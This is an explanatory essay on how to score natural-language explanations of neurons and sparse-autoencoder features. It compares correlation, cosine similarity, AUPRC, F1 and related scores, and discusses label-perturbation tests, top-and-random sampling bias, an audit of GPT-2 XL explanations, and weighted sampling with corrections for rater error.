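This can happen by accident. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports a case with an SAE for GPT-2 small, a model whose inputs normally begin with a special token that marks the start of the text. Without that token, the first word produced an internal vector about 29 times the usual length, and a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation fell on that position. Activations recomputed this way had a median correlation per feature of only 0.08 with those stored for the same excerpts on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and their explanations. Adding the start token raised the correlation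 to 0.98. A researcher who had scored explanations against the faulty activations might have blamed the explanations for low scores.

*r* is undefined if either list is constant, because the formula then divides zero by zero. If the simulator predicts the same value everywhere, the explanation hasn't helped it distinguish between inputs, and a score of 0 is reasonable because a constant accounts for none of the variance. Dropping such explanations instead would inflate a method's average by removing some of its worst failures. If the unit is silent on the whole test set, there is nothing to predict, and the researcher needs other inputs. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* does this for neurons that respond only to images, scoring them on image tokens alone.

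### Spearman correlation and cosine similarity

Other scores remove some of these weaknesses and add their own. The table shows which changes to the predictions can alter each score:

| Change to the predictions | Pearson | Spearman | Cosine | Unscaled *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive constant | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Add a constant | unchanged | unchanged | changes | changes |
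| Bend the scale but keep the order | changes | unchanged | changes | changes |
| Replace with one non-zero constant | undefined | undefined | defined | defined |

Spearman correlation solves the problem of curves and extreme values by using only ranks. In the example with activations of (0, 1, 10, 100), it equals 1. It also counts the cat and water unit's second meaning. If all the silent tokens share one rank, the 100 active tokens have similar ranks at the top, so activation strength hardly matters. "Cat" then scores about 0.77 and "cat or water" about 1.

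But this depends on the silent inputs being exactly tied. An ordinary neuron's small activations usually differ slightly from one silent input to the next, and so do a simulator's expected levels. Pearson correlation gives these differences almost no weight, while Spearman correlation spreads them over nearly the whole ranking.

Suppose a unit is strongly active on 100 of 10,000 inputs and near zero on the rest, and the simulator ranks those 100 above all others, in the right order. If the other 9,900 inputs are tied in both the activations and the predictions, Spearman correlation is close to 1. If their activations vary at random while their predictions are all zero, it falls to about 0.17. If both vary at random, it is about 0.03. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise attribute Spearman's poor results in their tests to the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept.

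Some of those results may also be due to how their code handles ties. Two yes-or-no lists have the same Spearman and Pearson correlation if tied inputs share their average rank, because each list of ranks still has only two values. In their simulations with such lists, the two scores behave very differently, which suggests the code gave tied inputs different ranks.

The choice between Pearson and Spearman can change which simulator looks better. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* compares GPT-4's published predictions for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons with those of Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options. Jev had the higher mean Pearson correlation (0.197 against 0.160) but the lower mean Spearman correlation (0.074 against 0.083). The Spearman difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051), though a version of Jev that used four levels instead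 of ten had a significantly lower Spearman correlation than GPT-4. The paper is a single-author preprint, but it compares the simulators directly on the same neurons and explanations.

Cosine similarity is the Pearson formula without the step of subtracting the averages:

cos(*a*, *c*) = Σ*a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / √(Σ*a*ᵢ² · Σ*c*ᵢ²).

This is the expression that approximated *r* for the cat and water unit, so cosine similarity has the same bias towards strong activations. Its advantage is that it gives a non-zero constant prediction a definite score, but that score can be very high. Suppose a neuron has activations of (5, 5, 5, 6), so only the last input stands out. An explanation that predicts (0, 0, 0, 1), picking out that input, has a cosine similarity of 0.57, while one that predicts (1, 1, 1, 1), covering every input, gets 0.997. Pearson correlation is 1 for the first explanation and undefined for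 the second.

Oikarinen and colleagues produced the same failure in a bird classifier whose neurons have known concepts. They added 1 to every activation and measured how well each score separated correct explanations from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Cosine similarity's result fell from 0.99 to 0.01 according to their text, or from 0.90 to 0.04 according to their table, while Pearson correlation's did not change. SAE features are zero on almost every token, so their average activations are small enough that the two scores nearly agree. The choice between the scores therefore matters mainly for ordinary neurons.

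## Does correlation catch explanations that are too broad or too narrow?

Premise 3 requires a score to fall both when an explanation covers inputs on which the unit is inactive and when it misses inputs on which the unit is active. Several popular scores fall in only one of these cases. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary neuron and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the correct explanation is "pet". The table below gives their figures, with the correlations added in the last column.

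| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal" because both cover every picture that activates the neuron. Precision is the same for "pet" and "dog" because neither covers a picture that leaves the neuron inactive. IoU and correlation reach 1 only for "pet". Correlation is undefined for "animal" because that explanation covers every picture, so its predictions never vary. If the set also contained a picture of a car, the correlation would be 0.35 for "animal" and 0.73 for "dog".

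### Deleting and adding labels

An example with six pictures is weak evidence about real networks, so Oikarinen and colleagues turned it into two tests. The tests vary only the score, which is one of four choices that describe any evaluation of an explanation in a framework called NeuronEval. The other three are the source of the predictions *c*, the level of detail (a whole image, a pixel, a token) and the dataset.

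Both tests start with a unit and a list of correct labels, 1 for each input that contains the unit's concept and 0 for every other input. The Missing Labels Test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "dog" when the concept is "pet". The Extra Labels Test imitates one that is too broad by changing enough 0s to 1s at random to roughly double the number of 1s. If the concept covers *m* of *n* inputs, each 0 becomes a 1 with probability *m*/(*n* − *m*).

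A good score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every score to the range 0 to 1 and counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of the units, regardless of how far beyond 0.001 it falls.

They ran the tests in eight settings:

- Four settings cover image classifiers trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. They include output neurons, which stand for the classes, and neurons from a late hidden layer.
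- Two settings use photographs of birds with labels for traits such as wing colour. One tests the concept neurons of a concept bottleneck model, and the other tests linear probes, which are directions in activation space that researchers have trained to detect a trait.
- Two settings use the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens.

Training ties each output neuron to one class or token, which is its obvious correct label. Hidden neurons have no such label, so the researchers gave each one the dataset label with the highest IoU. The table shows how often some of the scores fell, averaged over the eight settings.

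| Score | Missing Labels Test | Extra Labels Test | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fail |
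| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |

Only the top five of the 18 scores passed. Precision's 45.7% is close to chance because deleting labels at random leaves precision the same on average, so it rises about as often as it falls. Pearson correlation with top-and-random sampling failed the Extra Labels Test (60.3%) because a test set full of strong inputs makes it behave more like recall.

These results don't depend much on the details of the tests. On the output neurons of one ImageNet classifier, the researchers also tried deleting a quarter or two thirds of the labels, and increasing the number of labels by a third or tripling it. Correlation fell for more than 99.7% of the neurons every time. Changing the threshold from 0.001 to 0.0001 or 0.01 barely changed correlation's results.

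Some scores pass on average but fail in individual settings. Oikarinen and colleagues state a stricter rule on their project page than they apply in the paper, requiring a score to fall at least 90% of the time in *each setting*. Three of the five passing scores fail this rule. On the output neurons of the Places365 classifier, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of neurons in the Missing Labels Test, and AUPRC for 84%. Correlation and cosine similarity fell at least 97% of the time in every setting, and no other score stayed above 90% in all of them.

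The cut-off for "active" probably explains the result for F1. Suppose a concept covers 100 images, but only the neuron's top four images count as active, and all four contain the concept. F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 100) = 0.077. Removing half the labels leaves about 50, including two of the four active images on average, so F1 becomes 2 × 2 / (4 + 50) = 0.074. If three of the four keep their labels, F1 rises to 0.11. A very strict cut-off therefore makes F1 behave like precision. Correlation avoids this because it needs no cut-off, which supports premise 2 as much as premise 3.

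### Why rare units cause most failures

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 inputs out of a million, and an explanation covers those 1,000 and another 1,000 on which the unit is silent. A reader who expects activity wherever the explanation applies will be wrong on half of those inputs. But accuracy, the share of all inputs predicted correctly, is 0.999. AUC is even higher, at about 0.9995, because a randomly drawn silent input is very unlikely to be one of the 1,000 wrongly covered.

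Oikarinen and colleagues saw the same effect when they simulated ideal units. The next table shows how far two scores fell in each test, with correlation again on its usual scale from −1 to 1.

| Share of inputs on which the unit is active | Accuracy, half the labels missing | Accuracy, labels doubled | Correlation, half the labels missing | Correlation, labels doubled |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
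| 49.9% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Accuracy catches explanations that are too broad or too narrow when units are common, but becomes useless when they are rare. For rare units, correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall, so halving either factor lowers a perfect score of 1 by about 0.29. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) proves this limit for yes-or-no data. The paper was motivated by object detection, where the number of places in a picture that can be correctly labeled as containing no object is practically infinite.

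For common units, the two errors no longer lower correlation equally. If a unit is active on almost half of all inputs, an explanation that marks twice as many inputs as active covers nearly all of them. Its predictions are then almost constant, and correlation falls nearly to zero.

The results on real networks fit this account. Each bird trait appears in at least 5% of the photographs, while an ImageNet class covers 0.1% of the images. In the Extra Labels Test, AUC fell for 100% and 91% of the units in the two bird settings but for only 30% of the ImageNet output neurons. SAE features are often rarer still. The average feature in Paulo and colleagues' SAE is active on less than 0.05% of tokens. Such rarity is a strong reason not to rely on accuracy or AUC for these features unless the test set contains enough active inputs, and then the sampling also needs checking.

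### Random labels and real mistakes

Errors in real explanations aren't random. Someone who describes a "poodle" neuron too broadly will say "dog" rather than add unrelated concepts such as trucks and mushrooms. To account for this, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. They replaced the correct concept of 1,000 ImageNet output neurons with its smallest superclass, and the concept of 400 broader output neurons with its largest subclass. Correlation fell for 99.6% of the neurons when the concept was too broad and for 100% when it was too narrow.

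They call the results essentially identical to those with random labels. That is true of the scores that passed, but some failing scores did much better with real superclasses. AUC fell for 52% of neurons, up from 17% with random labels, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on active and on silent inputs) fell for 65%, up from none. This is probably because the smallest superclass of an ImageNet class can cover far more than twice as many images as the class itself, and a bigger error is easier to detect. The random test may therefore understate how well these scores detect everyday mistakes, but it doesn't overstate how well correlation does.

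### Units with several meanings

Polysemantic units are an important source of explanations that are too narrow. A popular model treats such a unit as a logical OR, active if the input contains, for example, cats *or* water. An explanation that mentions only cats then misses inputs that contain only water. Oikarinen and colleagues say their Missing Labels Test simulates this error. They match their Extra Labels Test to two other familiar errors. One is leaving out the context, such as answering "bird" for a neuron that is active only on flying birds. The other is naming something that all the most strongly activating inputs share but that also appears in many inputs where the neuron is inactive.

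The usual way of writing explanations makes narrow ones likely, because the explainer sees only a handful of top excerpts and can't discover a neuron's other meanings if those excerpts all share one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that produces several descriptions per unit. It collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model describe each cluster. OpenAI had labelled one neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

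This example is only suggestive, because PRISM always makes five clusters, even for a unit with one meaning. PRISM's developers handle that by measuring how similar the five descriptions are. Still, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a 2025 survey, credits the recognition of polysemantic neurons with the spread of SAEs and the development of methods that give a unit several descriptions.

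There is some evidence that overly narrow explanations score much lower on correlation. In a crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues, people judged single explanations for 100 neurons in each of two image models. Explanations from Oikarinen and Weng's method, limited here to one concept, averaged a correlation of 0.19. Two newer methods that use large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, averaged about 0.12. The researchers suspect that these methods produce overly specific explanations because they use only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, though they also mention uneven quality. They didn't test the two causes separately, and the winning method is their own. They expect the language-model methods to do better on SAE features, whose most strongly activating inputs are more representative of the rest.

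Many evaluations can't detect this kind of narrowness. In PRISM's evaluation, a model writes texts that fit a description, and the score measures whether the unit is more active on them than on control texts. If a unit responds to both cats and water, texts about cats will activate it, and the description "cat" will score very well. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, researchers who generate their test inputs tend to choose such scores because nobody has checked whether the control texts also contain the concept. Some labels are therefore missing, and a score that dropped when labels were missing would be too low for correct explanations. They suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combining the two.

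*Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes language-model features in a structured language instead of free text, reports a similar pattern. Scores based on generated examples penalise descriptions that are too broad but are lenient towards slightly narrow ones, while detection and fuzzing do the reverse. Reporting both kinds of score shows whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow, which correlation alone does not. For a rare unit, a correlation of 0.71 could mean that the explanation covers only half the inputs that activate the unit, or that half the inputs it covers do not activate it.

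The OR model also leaves out something important. It treats all of a unit's meanings as equally strong, and so, in effect, does a random deletion of labels, which removes strong and weak inputs in equal proportion. Take the invented cat and water unit again, which is three times as active on cats as on water. Here is what happens when the explanation "cat or water" becomes narrower in two different ways:

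| Change to "cat or water" | Tokens still covered | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| None | 60 cat, 40 water | 0.91 |
| Delete a random half of the labels | about 30 cat, 20 water | 0.65 |
| Delete "water" | 60 cat | 0.96 |

Correlation easily passes the Missing Labels Test on this unit. But an explainer's most likely mistake, leaving out the weaker meaning, *raises* the score. The check with WordNet subclasses removes a meaningful part of each concept, but only for output neurons. Their activations are probabilities, which are often close to 0 or 1, so weak responses to a second meaning are less likely to appear. Premise 3 therefore holds for units that respond about equally to all their meanings but can fail for others. Deleting the labels of the weakest inputs first, on hidden neurons, would show how often it fails.

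### Units whose correct explanation is known

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that the two label tests are necessary conditions. A score that fails shouldn't be used alone, but one that passes may still be poor. They therefore added a harder comparison, which tests whether a score can distinguish the correct explanation from a list of wrong ones.

They took units with known concepts, mainly output neurons, and scored every possible pair of a unit and an explanation. With 1,000 ImageNet neurons and 1,000 class names, this gives a million pairs, of which only 1,000 are correct. They then ranked the pairs by score and used AUPRC to measure how highly the correct ones ranked. A result of 1 means every correct pair ranked above every wrong one, and random guessing gives a result near 0. (In the tables here, the AUPRC row instead refers to one of the scores being tested.) For scores that need a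 cut-off, they chose the cut-off that worked best on 5% of the units and tested on the rest.

| Score | Average over ten settings | ImageNet classes only | ImageNet classes and superclasses | Average over three settings with labels from a model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.836 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.833 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.868 |
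| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.813 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.734 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.049 |

Correlation had the best average and ranked among the top three in every setting. The two ImageNet columns with ground-truth labels are the most relevant to premise 3. When the only wrong explanations are other classes, such as "goldfish" for a "poodle" neuron, almost any score works, including recall. Adding 400 superclasses, as both neurons and candidate explanations, introduces wrong explanations that are too broad or too narrow. Recall then drops from 0.999 to 0.083, while correlation drops by only 0.06.

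It is uncertain how far this carries over to other units. Training rewards the network for making its poodle output neuron active on poodles and nothing else, but sets no such target for hidden neurons. In the crowdsourced study's automated comparison, even the best single-concept explanations of hidden neurons averaged correlations of no more than about 0.30. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too strongly on the known-answer results, since output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. They are more confident in the label tests, where the effect of rarity follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend on the kind of unit.

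The source of the labels also matters. Both label tests, and most of the known-answer settings, use yes-or-no labels that come with the dataset, but in practice *c* usually comes from a model or from people. AUPRC beats correlation in all three settings in the last column, where the labels for ImageNet and Places365 come from SigLIP. This may be because AUPRC uses only the order of the predictions. SigLIP's probabilities may rise along a curve rather than a straight line as a concept becomes clearer, which would lower correlation without affecting AUPRC.

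Errors in human labels can also give a correct explanation a low score. In the crowdsourced study, raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in one image out of a thousand, a single rater with that error rate will wrongly mark about 130 images for every one that contains it. A perfect explanation of a yes-or-no unit would then have a correlation of only about 0.07, even though the rater catches most of the images that contain the concept. The researchers reduced this effect by combining ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was, so that a single mistaken "yes" counted for less.

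### The rivals that also pass

Four other scores also passed the label tests, so Premise 3 is not a reason to prefer correlation to them. More such scores are easy to construct. Oikarinen and colleagues found that if one score passes the first test and another passes the second, their harmonic mean usually passes both. F1 combines precision and recall in the same way. On ImageNet classes and superclasses, one such combination scored 0.889 with ground-truth labels, compared with 0.940 for correlation. With labels from SigLIP, the combination scored 0.704 and correlation scored 0.703.

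Some of the alternative metrics have other weaknesses. Cosine similarity fails when a neuron's average activation is far from zero. F1 and IoU depend on a cut-off, which seems to have worsened their results on Places365. The researchers note that one cut-off rarely suits every neuron.

AUPRC is correlation's most serious competitor. Correlation leads it in the known-answer comparison only because of the two bird settings, where correlation scored 0.888 and 0.468 and AUPRC scored 0.671 and 0.298. Over the other eight settings, AUPRC is very slightly ahead, with an average of 0.929 against 0.926. The bird settings still count, because a shared cut-off should cause trouble when traits vary in frequency. But anyone who prefers correlation to AUPRC has to rely mainly on premise 2. AUPRC needs a cut-off for the true activations and ignores differences in strength above it, whereas correlation uses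 the whole range.

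## How the choice of test inputs changes the score

Correlation passed the label tests when the test set was the whole dataset, but failed one of them when half the test set was made up of the inputs that activated the unit most strongly. Whether a score passes therefore depends on the test inputs as well as the formula.

The simplest choice is uniform sampling, which gives every input the same chance of selection. A correlation over a large uniform sample estimates the correlation over all inputs, which is the quantity of interest under the prediction view. But a small uniform sample is almost useless for a rare unit. Suppose a unit is active on 20 tokens in a million, and the test set is ten random passages of 64 tokens each. The chance that any of these 640 tokens activates the unit is about 1.3%. Otherwise the unit is inactive on every token and its correlation is undefined. A sample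 needs half a million tokens to contain ten active ones on average, and the simulator has to predict an activation for each token. If every neuron in GPT-2 XL were this rare, scoring all 307,200 would take about 150 billion predictions.

Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores with top-and-random sampling. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes their test as using ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The strong excerpts guarantee that the neuron is active somewhere in the test. The random ones are meant to expose explanations that predict activity where there is none, but the five together contain only 320 tokens.

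### A unit that responds to some uses of "stop"

Suppose the word "stop" occurs 100 times in a million tokens. A unit has an activation of 1 on the 20 occurrences that follow "don't" or "won't", and 0 on every other token. The explainer receives a few excerpts on which the unit activates, all containing "stop", and outputs the explanation "the word 'stop'". The simulator then predicts 1 on every "stop" and 0 elsewhere.

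Over the million tokens, this explanation has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2, so the correlation is about √0.2 ≈ 0.45. A score this far below 1 is fair, because a reader who expects the unit to be active on "stop" will be wrong four times out of five.

The ten-passage test gives a very different result. Each of the five top passages contains an active "stop", which the explanation predicts correctly. Only a silent "stop" could expose the mistake, and there are 80 of those in a million tokens. The 320 random tokens contain none of them with probability

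(1 − 80/1,000,000)³²⁰ ≈ 0.97.

If the top passages contain no silent "stop", the predictions match the activations on every token in about 97% of draws, and the explanation scores exactly 1. In a draw with five active tokens and one silent "stop", it still scores √(5/6) ≈ 0.91. Repeating the test and averaging the results would therefore not reveal the problem.

The test does catch explanations that are much too broad. Here are three explanations of the same unit, on the assumption that a tenth of all tokens are verbs:

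| Explanation | Correlation over a million tokens | Correlation on ten passages |
|---|---:|---:|
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "the word 'stop'" | 0.45 | 1.00 in about 97% of draws |
| "verbs" | 0.01 | about 0.27 |

"Verbs" scores badly because any passage contains several verbs that don't activate the unit. "The word 'stop'" is also wrong, but the word is so rare that the mistake hardly lowers the score. The second error is more worrying in practice, since an explainer who has seen the top excerpts is unlikely to write "verbs" but may well leave out the context.

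Adding more random text helps only slowly. With about 83,000 random tokens, or 1,300 passages, the test would be expected to contain one silent "stop" for every active one. The score would then be about 0.71, still far above 0.45.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* makes the same argument with a neuron that is active on "2000" and the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If *n*% of corpus examples contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random examples contains it is 1 − (1 − *n*%)⁵, or roughly 5*n*%. For a rare string, that chance is close to zero, so an explanation with a precision of 0.5 will usually get a perfect score.

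Top-and-random sampling can also hide the fact that an explanation is too narrow. In every 100,000 tokens, the invented cat and water unit is active on 60 cat tokens and, at a third of the strength, on 40 water tokens. Its five strongest passages will all be about cats. The 320 random tokens contain no water token in about 88% of draws, and in those draws "cat" and "cat or water" both score 1. The full dataset gives them different scores, but it wrongly ranks "cat" higher.

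### Where the bias towards recall comes from

In 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, described simulation scoring as biased towards recall. This seems to conflict with the results of Oikarinen and colleagues, who recommend correlation partly because it lacks this bias. They attribute the bias to top-and-random sampling instead.

Researchers can run a simulator on any set of inputs. For the "stop" unit, its predictions are the same in the million-token test and the ten-passage test, but the broad explanation passes only the ten-passage test. EleutherAI's criticism fairly describes how researchers usually ran simulation scoring, but it does not apply to simulation over a whole dataset, as Oikarinen and Weng ran it for image models.

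The label tests support this reading. For their top-and-random version, Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the unit's top 0.2% and 25 at random:

| Test | Correlation, uniform sampling | Correlation, top-and-random sampling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missing Labels Test, real units | 99.4% | 87.8% |
| Extra Labels Test, real units | 99.9% | 60.3% |
| Missing Labels Test, simulated ideal units | 100% | 100% |
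| Extra Labels Test, simulated ideal units | 100% | 43.6% |
| Units with known concepts (1 is perfect) | 0.877 | 0.661 |

The effect is clearest in the simulated units. With top-and-random sampling, the score still falls every time an explanation becomes too narrow, but it falls less than half the time when one becomes too broad. Recall behaves similarly.

The label tests in the table take their predictions from correct dataset labels, so they can't rule out that a particular simulator adds its own bias. The top-and-random version also used only 50 inputs, so its results depend more on chance than results from a full dataset would. A uniform sample of 50 would hardly be better, because a concept that appears in one image out of a thousand would be missing from about 95% of such samples. Top-and-random sampling is a poor substitute for the whole dataset, but for a unit that responds to a rare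 concept, it may still beat a uniform sample of the same size.

Using a smaller test set even raised Spearman correlation's result on units with known concepts, from 0.09 to 0.34. This is probably because the smaller set leaves out most of the inputs that don't activate the unit, which otherwise dominate the ranking. Spearman correlation still failed both label tests.

### An audit of highly rated explanations

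If top-and-random sampling lets broad explanations score well, some of the highest-scoring explanations in the original study should have low precision. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports an audit of 300 neurons, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose explanations had scored at least 0.8.

They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. They then checked whether the neuron was active on the phrase. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the explanation. They counted any activation above zero as active. They also checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

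The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Randomly chosen explanations had an F1 of 0, so these explanations do carry information about their neurons. But a reader relying on them would wrongly expect the neuron to activate on about a third of the phrases that fit its explanation, and would miss half of the text that did activate it.

Some of the errors look just like the "stop" example. One neuron's explanation was "the word 'most' and words related to comparison". The neuron was active on "most" in a sentence about most people, but not in one about the most talented artist in a group. Another neuron, supposedly for colour words, was active on "violet" but not on "magenta".

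Oikarinen and colleagues say that top-and-random sampling explains why the correlations were so high when the F1 scores were so modest. It probably explains part of the gap, but the audit also replaced correlation with F1, GPT-4's graded predictions with yes-or-no judgements, and ordinary text with a purpose-built test set. The cut-off at zero may matter too, because it counts faint activations that hardly affect a correlation. When the researchers fitted a rule that could move the cut-off, F1 rose only to 0.60, so the cut-off is unlikely to be the main cause. Computing the correlation for the same 300 neurons over a large uniform sample would show how much of the gap comes from the sampling.

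The precision of 0.64 was measured on a purpose-built list of examples, and precision on natural text could be higher or lower. GPT-3.5 might list "magenta" once and "red" once, although "red" is far more common in ordinary text. An explanation that works for common colours but fails for rare ones would therefore do worse in the audit than on a random page. The researchers see this as an advantage, and it does make the test good at finding mistakes: half of their test for "year 2000 and 2001" would contain "2001", while a random sample would almost never contain it.

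The audit found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the original score. This is weak evidence that better scores don't go with better explanations, because every neuron in the audit scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range hides relationships. Suppose that F1 and the original score had a correlation of 0.6 over all neurons, and that scores in the audited group varied a quarter as much as scores in general. If the relationship were linear, with even scatter around the line, the correlation within the group would be only about 0.18.

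With 300 neurons, the 95% confidence interval around −0.1 runs from about −0.21 to 0.01. This excludes 0.18, so under these assumptions the narrow range alone would not explain the result. The audit gives no reason to prefer an explanation that scored 0.95 to one that scored 0.85. It can't show whether an explanation that scored 0.85 is better than one that scored 0.2, because it included none that scored 0.2.

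### Sampling informative inputs and correcting for it

Researchers can oversample the informative inputs without biasing the score if they correct for the oversampling when they calculate it. *Beyond Top Activations* does this for human evaluations of image neuron explanations. Calculating a neuron's activations on all 50,000 images takes little compute, but asking people whether the concept is present in each image is expensive. Labeling the whole set for a few thousand neurons would cost close to a million dollars.

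To see how the method works, write the activations and labels in standard units:

*u*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − ā) / sd(*a*) and *v*ᵢ = (*c*ᵢ − c̄) / sd(*c*).

The correlation over all *n* images is then the average of the products *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. If researchers draw *m* images and image *i* has probability *Q*ᵢ in each draw, they can estimate this average as

*r* ≈ (1/*m*) Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (*nQ*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the images drawn. Under uniform sampling *Q*ᵢ = 1/*n*, and the weight 1/(*nQ*ᵢ) is 1. An image with ten times that chance of selection gets a tenth of the weight, so the estimate still refers to the whole dataset.

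The remaining question is which probabilities give the most precise estimate. The variance of a single weighted term is

Σ (*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ)² / (*n*²*Q*ᵢ) − *r*²,

with the sum over all images. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first part is at least (Σ|*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ|/*n*)², and it reaches this minimum when *Q*ᵢ is proportional to |*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ|. Researchers should therefore draw each image in proportion to the size of its contribution to the correlation.

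They can't do this exactly, because *v* depends on the labels that they want to collect. The study uses guesses from SigLIP and mixes in some uniform sampling:

*Q*ᵢ = 0.8*g*ᵢ + 0.2/*n*,

where *g*ᵢ is proportional to |*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ| with SigLIP's guess in place of the true label. The uniform part means that an image still has a chance of selection if SigLIP wrongly considers it irrelevant. It also keeps every weight at or below 5, so that one surprising image can't swamp the estimate.

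Guided sampling reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. The gain depends heavily on how well SigLIP detects a neuron's concept. For the 1,059 of 2,048 neurons whose concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly, guided sampling with 180 images had an average relative error of 0.09, compared with 0.68 for uniform sampling. For the 217 neurons whose concepts SigLIP could barely detect, both methods had an error of 0.27.

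The method needs some extra care with very sparse units. The rule for *Q* minimises the error in the average of *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ and treats sd(*c*) as known, but an explanation that is too broad lowers the correlation by raising sd(*c*). For the "stop" unit, *u* is about 224 on an active token and −0.004 on a silent one, so the rule would make an active token about 50,000 times as likely to enter the sample as a silent one. If the researcher also estimated sd(*c*) from that sample, the broad explanation could again appear perfect. This is less of a concern for ordinary image neurons, which are active to some degree on many images.

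Reweighting the ten-passage test would not help either, because in 97% of draws it contains no silent "stop" to reweight. The sample has to include inputs that the explanation covers, whatever their activation. A researcher could search the text for "stop", check 50 of its 100 occurrences, and check 50 other tokens. Each sampled "stop" then represents 2 tokens, and each other sampled token represents 19,998. On average, the neuron will be active on 10 of the 50 sampled occurrences, which gives the correct score of 0.45. In nearly four draws out of five, the estimate will be between 0.40 and 0.49. This method uses 100 tokens, fewer than a sixth of the 640 in the ten-passage test.

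### Correcting for raters' mistakes

The final version of *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that the raters, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 23% of the time, up from about 13% in an earlier draft. At a 23% error rate, a perfect explanation of a yes-or-no unit that responds to one image in a thousand would score only about 0.04 with a single rater.

The study collects several ratings per image and combines them with Bayes' rule. Let π be the probability, before any ratings, that the concept is present, and let η be the error rate. If *k* of *m* raters answer "yes", the label becomes

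*c* = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ].

With three raters and an error rate of 23%, the results are as follows:

| "Yes" ratings out of 3 | Majority vote | Average | Bayes, π = 0.05 | Bayes, π = 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

Two "yes" ratings decide a majority vote, but for a rare concept they are still more likely to be wrong than right. Bayes' rule accounts for this through the prior, π. The researchers tried setting π to 0.05 for every image and setting it separately for each image based on SigLIP's guess.

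The formula assumes that all raters make independent mistakes at the same rate on every image. This can't be quite right, since some concepts are harder to judge than others. The researchers tried a model with varying error rates, but it did slightly worse. Better raters would help more. In a validation test on ten neurons, three of the researchers rated images and reached an agreement of 0.77 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, while the paid raters reached 0.40.

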